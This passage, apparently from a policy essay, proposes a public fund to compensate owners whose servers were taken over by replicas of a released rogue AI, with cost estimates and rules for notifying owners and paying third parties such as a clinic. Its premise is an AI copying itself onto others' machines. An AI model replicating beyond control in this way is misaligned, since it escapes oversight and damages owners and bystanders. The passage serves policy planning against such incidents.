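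Paying owners anyway would be fairer, because everyone benefits from removing the AI but only a few owners bear the cost. Owners who expect to be paid are also more likely to report a replica. Replacing a server with two H100s for two days would cost between $240 and $384 at current rental prices, so a fund could do this for 10,000 owners for less than $4 million. Compensation for lost data and lost business would cost more, but the fund could pay it without waiting to find out who released the AI. The government could then try to recover the money from the developer or from whoever released it.

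A fund would have to tell owners what happened to their machines, since people can't claim for damage they think was an ordinary breakdown. It would also have to accept claims from people who never signed an agreement, such as a clinic whose connection went down because a replica was running next door.
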